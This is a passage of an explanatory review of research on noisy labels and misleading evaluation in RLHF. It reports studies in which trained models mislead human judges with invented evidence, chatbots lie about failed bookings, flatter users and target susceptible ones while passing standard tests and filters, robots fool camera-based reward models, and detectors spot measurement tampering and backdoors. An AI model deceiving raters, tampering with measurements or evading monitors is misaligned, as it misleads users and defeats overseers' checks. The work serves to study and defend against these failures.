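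Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which a model trained entirely on supposedly wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on right answers. They found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the automatic checker had failed to recognise a correct answer in an unusual format. After they removed these answers, training on wrong answers did no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box.

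By contrast, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that some models tolerate a lot of error. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues that errors below a threshold mostly slow learning down.

| Study | What was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Rate or Fate?* | A checker that errs at random | Slower learning, unless wrong attempts pass more often than right ones |
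| Rahman and colleagues | The model's own commonest wrong answer replaces the recorded one | Qwen models keep their gains in maths and science with up to 70% wrong; Llama models do worse from 50% |
| Zhu and Kang | Wrong answers that a model wrote, after re-checking | Accuracy 1.5% lower with 10% wrong and about 10% lower with all wrong |
| Zhu and Kang | Random numbers as answers | Worse than before training |
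| Zhu and Kang | People's mistakes in database queries | Accuracy 6 to 12% lower than with corrected queries |

Much of the conflict comes from differences in the kind of error. *Rate or Fate?* summarises a checker by J, the share of right attempts it passes minus the share of wrong attempts it passes. If it passes 70% of right attempts and 40% of wrong ones, J is 0.3. Right answers still receive more reward on average, so learning is slower but still moves towards them. When J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average and come to dominate.

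Unlike a checker that makes random errors, a wrong answer key rejects every correct attempt at its problem and accepts the same wrong answer every time, so more attempts don't average the error out. J is negative for that problem, however many other problems have correct keys. The policy can still improve if the correct keys teach it methods that work generally, but it can also memorise the wrong answers.

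That may be why the models in Rahman and colleagues' tests differed so much. The Llama model earned rewards on corrupted maths problems almost as fast as on clean ones, which suggests it was memorising answers, and its written reasoning often failed to support its answers. A Llama model first trained on more mathematical text and worked reasoning improved even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Qwen models had a similar problem on graph puzzles, which are probably rare in their training data, and they also got worse on these puzzles when 50% or more of the labels were wrong.

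The papers also judge models by different standards. Rahman and colleagues emphasise whether a model still improves, while Zhu and Kang emphasise how far it falls short of one trained on clean data, though a model can do both. The papers hardly disagree at low error rates, since a loss of 1.5% with a tenth of the answers wrong is only mildly "destructive".

Raters' mistakes are often shared, like errors in an answer key, because an answer that fools one person tends to fool others. The database test comes closest to this because people made its errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a widely used dataset, found mistakes in 62% of them, and trained models on the original and corrected versions. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that AI judges' mistakes are also neither uniform nor independent, because they vary with the order of the answers and the wording of the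 prompt.

### Ensembles, corrected losses and a few clean labels

One remedy for overoptimisation is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately on the same task. The developer can score each answer by the lowest score any member gives it. This helps only to the extent that the members make different mistakes. In the made-up example from the start, a reward model wrongly gave 8 points to half of a policy's odd, worthless answers, and best-of-16 returned answers worth 2.6 on average. With four reward models whose errors were independent, only one odd answer in 16 would get 8 points from all of them, and best-of-16 would return answers worth 5.4 on average. With best-of-64, the average would drop to 4.0, so the ensemble postpones the decline without preventing it.

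*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites Coste and colleagues (2024), who found that ensembles of reward models help against overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who found that these ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Models that learn from the same biased labels tend to share the bias.

A developer who knows how often labels are wrong can instead correct the loss. If a share ε of labels is reversed at random, training can use:

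corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

With a reversal rate of ε = 0.2, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the opposite label a weight of −0.33. Averaged over the random reversals, this weighted loss equals the loss on the true labels. It becomes less stable as ε rises because the weights grow, reaching 3 and −2 when ε is 0.4.

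The formula requires the correct error rate ε, but real error rates vary between items. Zhu and Kang tested a related correction in reasoning training and gave it the true overall error rate, which no developer would know. Neither this correction nor four other algorithms designed to stabilize training brought consistent improvement. With half the answers wrong, all five finished 3 to 7% below ordinary training on clean data.

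Labels alone generally aren't enough to estimate a separate error rate for each item. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SelectiveRM, a method that avoids estimating these rates. It compares each label with the model's predictions for similar answers and leaves out the labels that fit worst.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of trusted labels instead. One network estimates, for every answer, how likely a good rating is to have become a bad one and the reverse. It adjusts these estimates until the repaired labels match the trusted labels on similar answers. The reward model then trains on a corrected loss with a different weight for each item. In tests on three datasets, 5% of the training labels stayed clean and the researchers corrupted the rest. The table gives the R² of each reward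 model's predictions on clean test data, where zero is no better than predicting the average every time:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Corrected loss with one error rate for all items | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM, without clean labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| TrainRef, the best rival method with clean labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
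| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

CleanRM beat all 20 rival methods on this measure, though several had a lower average absolute error. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model against each reward model and tested its resistance to harmful requests on HarmBench. It scored 0.67 with the ordinarily trained reward model, 0.73 with SelectiveRM and 0.79 with CleanRM.

SelectiveRM achieves most of its gain over ordinary training without any clean labels. But it treats a label's disagreement with similar cases as a sign of error. If 62% of raters prefer an agreeable wrong answer, the filter would tend to remove the labels of the 38% who chose the correct one. It could also discard a minority's honest preferences.

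Trusted labels could correct that kind of bias if the people who supply them don't share it. The CleanRM experiments didn't test this, because their "clean" labels were the datasets' existing ones and a program introduced all the errors. So far, the method also works only with ratings of single answers, not comparisons. Trusted labels for 5% of a dataset the size of HH-RLHF would mean about 8,000 labels from experts with enough time and knowledge to catch what the other raters missed.

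## Experiments on how easily human judges are misled

Measuring how often people approve convincing wrong answers requires human judges and questions with known answers. Experiments that use a gold model can't measure this, because a gold model doesn't skim or run out of time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that judges approved many more wrong answers after RLHF than before it, while the models' accuracy barely changed. Critics have since questioned how the team trained the models, but not what the judges did.

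### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people from the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but few people could read it all in that time. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

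| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | After | Judges' overall error rate, before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

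Approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. These figures cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. In the first row, judges ended up doing worse than chance.

The judges put at least as much effort into the programs written after RLHF, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Error rates rose for more than 70% of the readers and for nine of the ten programmers, although with so few programmers that result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

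Before RLHF, the reading model's errors were often easy to spot. For example, it might start by defending answer A and end by defending B. After RLHF, it defended one answer throughout, with invented evidence or fragments picked from the passage. In one case it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree.

The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on running tests. An incorrect program could pass all of the three to five tests a judge wrote. In one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of them, but its layout made the mistake easy to find.

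The reward helps explain the programming result. That task used no reward model. Training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had found that judges wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. The policy therefore learned to pass the kind of tests that judges used. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

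### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that flaws in the training may explain much of the effect. In the reading task, training cut each story short. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86 to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all. A policy trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

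They then supplied the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The stories made the largest difference to accuracy, but the new model or the reasoning step must have mattered too.

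Chandna and colleagues tested only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model, and they did not repeat the human study. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still have become more persuasive when it is wrong. They also found that the programming set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming result.

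*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting long inputs is common in reinforcement learning software, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long document. They still describe the misleading behaviour as unintended. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice.

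The criticism doesn't change the finding that people who had the passage in front of them approved more of the wrong answers, but it weakens the claim that a standard RLHF pipeline produces such answers by default. The reading experiment is better evidence about RLHF with a reward model that can't check the facts, like the rater in the software-installation example who saw only the log.

### Choice blindness

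Wen studied judges who didn't know the right answer, and Wu asked whether raters even know which answer they preferred. Wu adapted an experiment that Johansson, Hall and colleagues published in 2005. They asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs and then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Later experiments also found it in moral and political opinions, although people noticed between a third and a half of those swaps.

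Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF. After some choices, a new page showed the selected answer and asked the participant to explain the decision. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

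One question was why Lucifer is known as the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, then saw the other answer, that Lucifer is itself a planet. The participant praised this second answer as "specific and accurate".

That example is less typical than the 91% figure suggests. AI raters, with manual checks, sorted the explanations by what they drew on:

| What the explanation drew on | Share of swaps |
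|---|---|
| The participant said this was not the answer they had chosen | 9% |
| Details from the answer on the page | 21% |
| Details from the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly justified a choice the person hadn't made. More than a third described the answer the person had actually picked, which suggests some memory of it. Some participants may have noticed the swap and said nothing, because Wu counted a detection only if the explanation mentioned it. Nine people who never objected later described the trick in a questionnaire.

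Wu's 91% suggests that many preferences between chatbot answers are too weak for people to notice a reversal. This fits the earlier finding that raters often reverse their own choices when they repeat a comparison. The 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because participants had made their choices before the swap. Real annotation systems also don't swap answers and usually don't ask for a written reason. They record the choice as the rater makes it, often with both answers still on screen.

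### AI judges as replacements

Developers who distrust human raters can use language models instead. Wu tested fifteen models with a similar trick. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. Wu then responded as though the model had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false claim about their choice at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

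The models had an advantage over the human participants because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu asked for a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also became significantly easier to fool, while six stayed close to perfect. Some models therefore seem to have relied on comparing the new statement with their earlier explanation.

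Open disagreement had a much larger effect. Wu correctly named the model's choice but added that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable results, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. A judge that gives way this often adds little to the objector's opinion, though it may have good reason to think again when somebody objects. An automated labelling system can avoid the problem by not expressing an opinion to its judge. That wouldn't help if the answers themselves were persuasive and wrong, which Wu's experiment didn't test.

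### Rating advice before its results are known

Someone who rates advice straight after a conversation has to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare two values that a rating could reflect:

foresight value = average payoff, using what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = average payoff, using a forecast that the assistant's words cannot influence

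The main test used a made-up online shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot has the specifications. Buying the cheapest suitable item is worth 1, and buying a more expensive suitable item is worth the cheapest one's price divided by the price paid. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying an unsuitable item is worth −1.

Suppose the cheapest television has a 20% chance of being 8K. Buying it has an expected payoff of −0.6 (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1). If the chatbot convinces the customer that the television is certainly 8K, the customer expects a payoff of 1 and rates the chatbot based on that expectation.

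Liang and colleagues trained one assistant on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater learned whether the purchase met the requirement. A large language model played both the customer and the rater during training. They then tested the assistants on 200 people, 100 per assistant. Participants read the assistant's replies, decided whether to buy and gave a rating from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to return the item.

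| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average payoff | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the immediate ratings would have seen no meaningful difference between the assistants. Customers of the assistant trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, and their immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with their payoffs.

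Hindsight was unusually easy to provide here because the participants were playing a role with a stated requirement, and a single sentence could reveal the outcome. Advice about a career or an illness may take years to prove right or wrong, and other causes will affect the result. Liang and colleagues propose simulating the consequences with a model and showing them to the rater. They argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to deceive, because nothing the assistant says can change the forecast. Simulated consequences are harder to influence by flattering the rater, but they are still a proxy. If the simulator is consistently too optimistic about some product, an assistant could still learn to recommend it.

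In a follow-up, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, looked at what training on immediate satisfaction did to the assistant's claims. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The table shows how often a Llama 3 assistant claimed that the cheapest item had the feature the customer wanted:

| What the product data showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
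|---|---|---|
| The item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The raters in training were again simulated. To see whether the assistant had simply become confused about the products, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each statement being true. They then calculated:

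Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between that probability and what the assistant told the customer|

The index is 0 when claims follow the probabilities perfectly and 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by about 0.29 after RLHF. The training changed what the assistant told customers more than it changed its answers to direct questions.

This work used human raters only to check an AI judge that looked for misleading language, such as vague qualifiers and true statements that leave a false impression. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, agreement between people was only slightly better than chance (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The AI judge matched the majority's verdict 70 to 90% of the time. Single raters would therefore give very noisy labels for misleading language, even though it is the fault a developer would most want them to catch.

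### How people rate flattery

In the shop, people's ratings fell once they learned the facts, but people who get personal advice often never learn such facts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how people respond when an AI takes their side in a conflict.

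In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants spent eight rounds of live chat discussing a real conflict from their own past. The table gives the estimated effect of an approving AI compared with a disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale:

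| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends | Quality of the reply | Intention to use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's stated source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

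Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval. A reward model trained on the quality ratings would learn to favour the replies that made apologies less likely.

The replies swayed people equally whether their tone was warm or neutral. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply rated it lower than those who thought a person had, but it influenced them just as much. Telling users that they are reading an AI's opinion is therefore unlikely to protect them.

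The comparison included no neutral reply, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. The live chat is the least clear case. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, hidden instructions told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Nobody had established who was in the wrong in these real conflicts, so the disapproving chatbot will sometimes have been unfair and may have deserved a low rating.

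Participants preferred approval less strongly when the conflict was their own than when it was imagined. This doesn't support Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is worst when people rate answers to their own questions, but it doesn't test the conjecture either, because the live chats differed from the single replies in too many other ways.

### Helping people judge

Hindsight helps when somebody can find out or simulate what happened. Other aids are meant to make faults in the answer itself easier to see. Wen and colleagues list splitting a task into smaller parts, generating test cases, and having models critique the answer or debate it. They point out that most studies of these aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, and name Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study of critiques as an exception. An aid that helps judges find ordinary mistakes might not help much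 when training has made a wrong answer convincing.

Generated test cases address the weakness in the programming experiment most directly, since the judges' own tests were few and simple. But if developers trained a policy on the verdicts of judges who used those tests, the policy could learn to pass the new tests too. The tests would have to cover what people want from the program, not only the mistakes earlier models made.

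More time might also help judges. The reading benchmark's correct answers come from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit, so people can answer these questions if they have long enough. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit. Such careful checking is also too expensive for most training labels.

The researchers tested an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. Such detectors had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. On programs from ordinary RLHF, the detector did little better than guessing. This may be because the planted flaws came with a distinctive internal signal, whereas a policy that has only learned to pass easy tests may contain no sign that its program is wrong.

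Wu suggests that developers ask raters to report their confidence, repeat comparisons as a consistency check, or set out their criteria before choosing. Wu didn't test these ideas. They could help identify weakly held preferences, but they would help less against fabricated evidence, because a judge who believes it may be both confident and consistent. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, RLHF increased the number of wrong arguments that judges accepted with 100% confidence.

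## Experiments in which an AI can deceive sensors or manipulate simulated raters

The judges in those experiments could consult the real passage or run the real program. An AI that acts in the world can also change the evidence, for example by blocking a camera or replacing the code that runs a check. An AI that talks to its raters can manipulate their judgement, for example by telling a dependent user what they want to hear. Better instruments help against tampering with evidence, but they do little when a rater sees everything and approves anyway.

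### A hand in front of the camera

*Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's 2017 account of its work with Christiano and colleagues, describes the best-known case of a misleading camera view, which arose by accident. Raters watched video clips of a simulated robot trying to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it.

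The raters labelled honestly, but even careful ones couldn't tell hovering from grasping in a flat image. The robot needed only trial and error to find a position that earned their approval, not any concept of cameras or people. Lang and colleagues would call the result deceptive inflation.

OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. It could do this only after someone noticed the trick.

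### The right action on the wrong drawer

Robot developers increasingly replace human raters who watch video with a visual reward model, a network that scores an attempt from camera images and a written instruction. One such model, Robometer, takes eight frames and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies using rewards from Robometer and another such model, RoboReward-8B. They then checked the robots' behavior against the simulator's record of positions and contacts, which the reward models never see.

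In the main task the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before this training, the policy succeeded 17.2% of the time, and 14.1% of the time it failed by pulling the upper drawer further open instead. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
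| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with the other drawers put back first | +14.1 | +1.9 |

A developer who tracked only the success rate would have been pleased with the first row. Robometer's overall accuracy would also have looked fine, since it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But it scored a random success above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Wrong-drawer failures made up only about 17% of the failures, so Robometer's 91% accuracy on the rest kept its overall accuracy high.

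Under mild optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the outcomes it competes with, as in Shapira and colleagues' analysis of sycophancy. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 across all attempts. Most failures were fumbles that achieved little and scored low, so training replaced fumbles with both successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though Robometer scored the right drawer slightly higher.

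Gentler optimisation only slowed the effect, and harder optimisation could be worse. In a simpler set-up, training only chose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steered the robot. One optimiser lowered the success rate there, while wrong-drawer failures became dominant.

The camera showed the wrong drawer opening, so a person watching the video could have seen the mistake. Robometer seems to detect that a drawer is opening, but not whether it is the one named in the instruction. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. Better training data could therefore help, and the researchers recommend including examples of the same action performed on another object.

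Luo and colleagues also tested whether they could predict the failure. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose cubes by position, so it sometimes stacked the decoy instead, and Robometer's scores also depended partly on position. They predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in only one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

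The drawer result also held on a physical robot, with 120 trials for the initial policy and 120 for each training reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials with the initial policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on task completion.

A developer can run the same check before training. It requires collecting one batch of attempts by the initial policy (120 to 512 in these studies) and sorting them into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. The check was correct in all nine studies, though in two the researchers applied it only after training. It can detect only the kinds of failure that the initial policy already produces and that someone thought to label separately.

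The repair in the table's last row needs no labels. After each attempt, a program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position in the simulator, renders the images again and rescores them with Robometer, so opening the wrong drawer earns nothing. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, this eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. A simpler rule, giving no reward if any other object moves, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers. The repair requires a simulator during training, but the policies it produced also did well on the physical robot.

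### Learning from botched tampering

Luo and colleagues could always look up the truth in the simulator. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) asks what a developer could do without that access. The paper assumes that several instruments measure the same outcome. It also assumes that the developer has a small trusted set of examples, in which people understand the actions well enough to rule out tampering, and a much larger untrusted set, in which some examples involve tampering but nobody knows which.

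The task is to separate real positives, where every measurement is favourable and the outcome is good, from fake positives, where every measurement is favourable but the outcome is bad. Roger and colleagues built four text datasets for this:

| Dataset | What the developer wants to know | Measurements | How a fake positive arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Does a Python list still contain a "diamond" object after some code runs? | The list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether printing it shows "Diamond" | The code adds lookalikes or rewrites the measuring functions |
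| Generated stories | Does an AI in a story reach its profit target? | Three checks by an auditor, such as calling the bank | The AI plans to deceive the auditor, for example with a forged bank website |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a condition that triggers three edits? | Whether the edited text has three matching properties | Other conditions trigger similar edits |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Five to ten test cases | A wrong program passes all of them |

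The first dataset represents the diamond vault in code. It has 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted examples, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, and 15% have conflicting measurements, for instance because the code faked the diamond's hardness but not its shine.

The detection methods start from a language model trained to predict the measurements. As in ARC's thought experiment, the model's internal activity may contain information about whether the measurements were tampered with. The best method, which Roger and colleagues call probing for evidence of tampering, looks for this information with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the internal activity as input. The probe learns to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements conflict, because a conflict suggests an attempt at tampering that only partly worked. The researchers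 hope successful tampering looks similar inside the model, even though the measurements then agree.

The score is the chance that a method ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.95 on the diamond data and 0.86 on the stories. Two other methods also did well on the diamond data. Training a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fake positives would look stranger than real ones, scored 0.91. Leaving the untrusted positives out when training the model's overall verdict scored 0.89.

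The other two datasets were harder. On text properties, probing beat the simplest methods but did far worse than a probe trained on the true answers. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest ones. Roger and colleagues note that conflicting measurements aren't good evidence of tampering in either dataset. An honest but mistaken program will often pass some tests and fail others. The method also needs botched tampering attempts as training data, so it wouldn't work on an AI that never botched one.

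Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, tested an approach that ignores the untrusted measurements. It trains two classifiers to agree with the labels on trusted examples but disagree confidently on the untrusted examples where they already differ most. Ideally, one classifier ends up tracking the measurements and the other the truth. The approach scored within 0.01 of probing on the diamond data and well above the simple methods on the stories. Probing still scored highest on both, with 0.985 and 0.961 in this rerun. Those scores are higher than in the original study, which Daniels and colleagues tentatively attribute to chance differences in training. They warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

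*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a related method that needs only a small trusted set and the network itself. It makes many small random changes to the network's weights and records each altered network's loss, a measure of how well it reproduces the original output. If the output came from normal processing, its loss should rise and fall with the loss on trusted examples. The method scored at least 0.98 on several language models with backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour. But the researchers knew the backdoors were there, and the detector Wen and colleagues tried didn't carry over from planted flaws to programs from ordinary RLHF.

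### What counts as tampering

Replacing a camera feed is clearly tampering, but a chatbot that words its answer to please the rater is harder to classify. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a later essay by the team behind the four datasets, reports that they have found no precise definition for deciding whether a dataset has the right structure. One commenter argued that manipulating users differs only by degree from the behaviour developers want, whereas rewriting the reward system is a separate kind of act. If so, detectors should work better when an AI alters instruments than when it influences people.

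The same commenter pointed out that penalising detected tampering during training rewards an AI for not tampering, but also for tampering in ways the detector misses. The team hopes that high ratings earned by tampering have a recognisably different cause inside the AI, so that a detector examining the AI's internal activity could keep working as the AI improves. Their experiments don't test this, because the team wrote the tampering examples in advance and no AI was trying to get past the detector.

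*The Deception Problem*, a summary of work at the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that models trained against a lie detector stayed honest only when developers limited how far the model could move from an honest starting model and set a high penalty for detected lies. A KL limit can thus do more than delay overoptimisation if the starting policy is honest.

### Chatbots that find the susceptible users

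*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies influence on the rater's own judgement. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then repeated the process.

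They chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

| Situation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
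| Advice on trying something harmful | A good mood after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In the booking case, the user can't see the error message, so the chatbot can lie about what happened. It can also change what the user wants, for example by questioning a trip to New York because of the weather. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

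At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is least realistic in the therapy case. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of those users reward good advice. The background text for the rest implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held with subtler background text that did not call these users gullible.

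KL-penalised training helps explain why it was enough for 2% of users to be susceptible. In the optimal policy, the tradeoff between reward and drift from the starting policy is made separately for each prompt, so good ratings from other users don't protect susceptible users if the policy can tell the two groups apart. Targeting susceptible users also adds little to the average KL divergence. Suppose the starting policy would encourage a relapse once in a thousand tries, and the trained policy always does so with susceptible users. The KL divergence is then 6.9 nats in their conversations but only 0.14 nats averaged over all users.

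Averages hide the behaviour from a developer for the same reason. If 2% of users are susceptible, a chatbot that harmed all of them and nobody else would behave well in 98% of conversations. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users was indistinguishable from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, because those tests don't contain the cues that set off the behaviour. The behaviour resembles the backdoors that Keenan and colleagues looked for, but nobody planted it deliberately.

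### Safeguards that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data, including HH-RLHF, into the training. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, the chatbot's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only slightly. Its scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard was working.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried several versions of the filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that graded harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was reliably best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter had trouble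 detecting. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the overtly harmful examples, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed.

Asking the chatbot to reason in writing before it replied didn't help either, because the reasoning almost never led it to reject the harmful answer. It usually argued that the answer was good for the user, even though training had never rewarded written reasoning. Someone monitoring the reasoning for open malice would therefore have missed most cases.

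An AI judge could recognise the overt cases if it read conversations like those used in training. Usually only the developer can run that check, because outsiders don't have the training prompts. The developer would also need to look at individual flagged conversations or at results for separate groups of users, because the overall rate would still look reassuring.

The study's main weakness is that a language model following instructions played its users. Williams and colleagues decided what those users would reward, and they concede that the users who enjoy a harmful activity and then rate the chatbot more highly are unrealistic. The experiments show that a chatbot can learn through training to identify susceptible users if such users exist and reveal their susceptibility, but they can't establish how many real users would reward encouragement to relapse or how clearly a real conversation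 would identify them. The researchers didn't test this on people because of the cost and the ethical problems.

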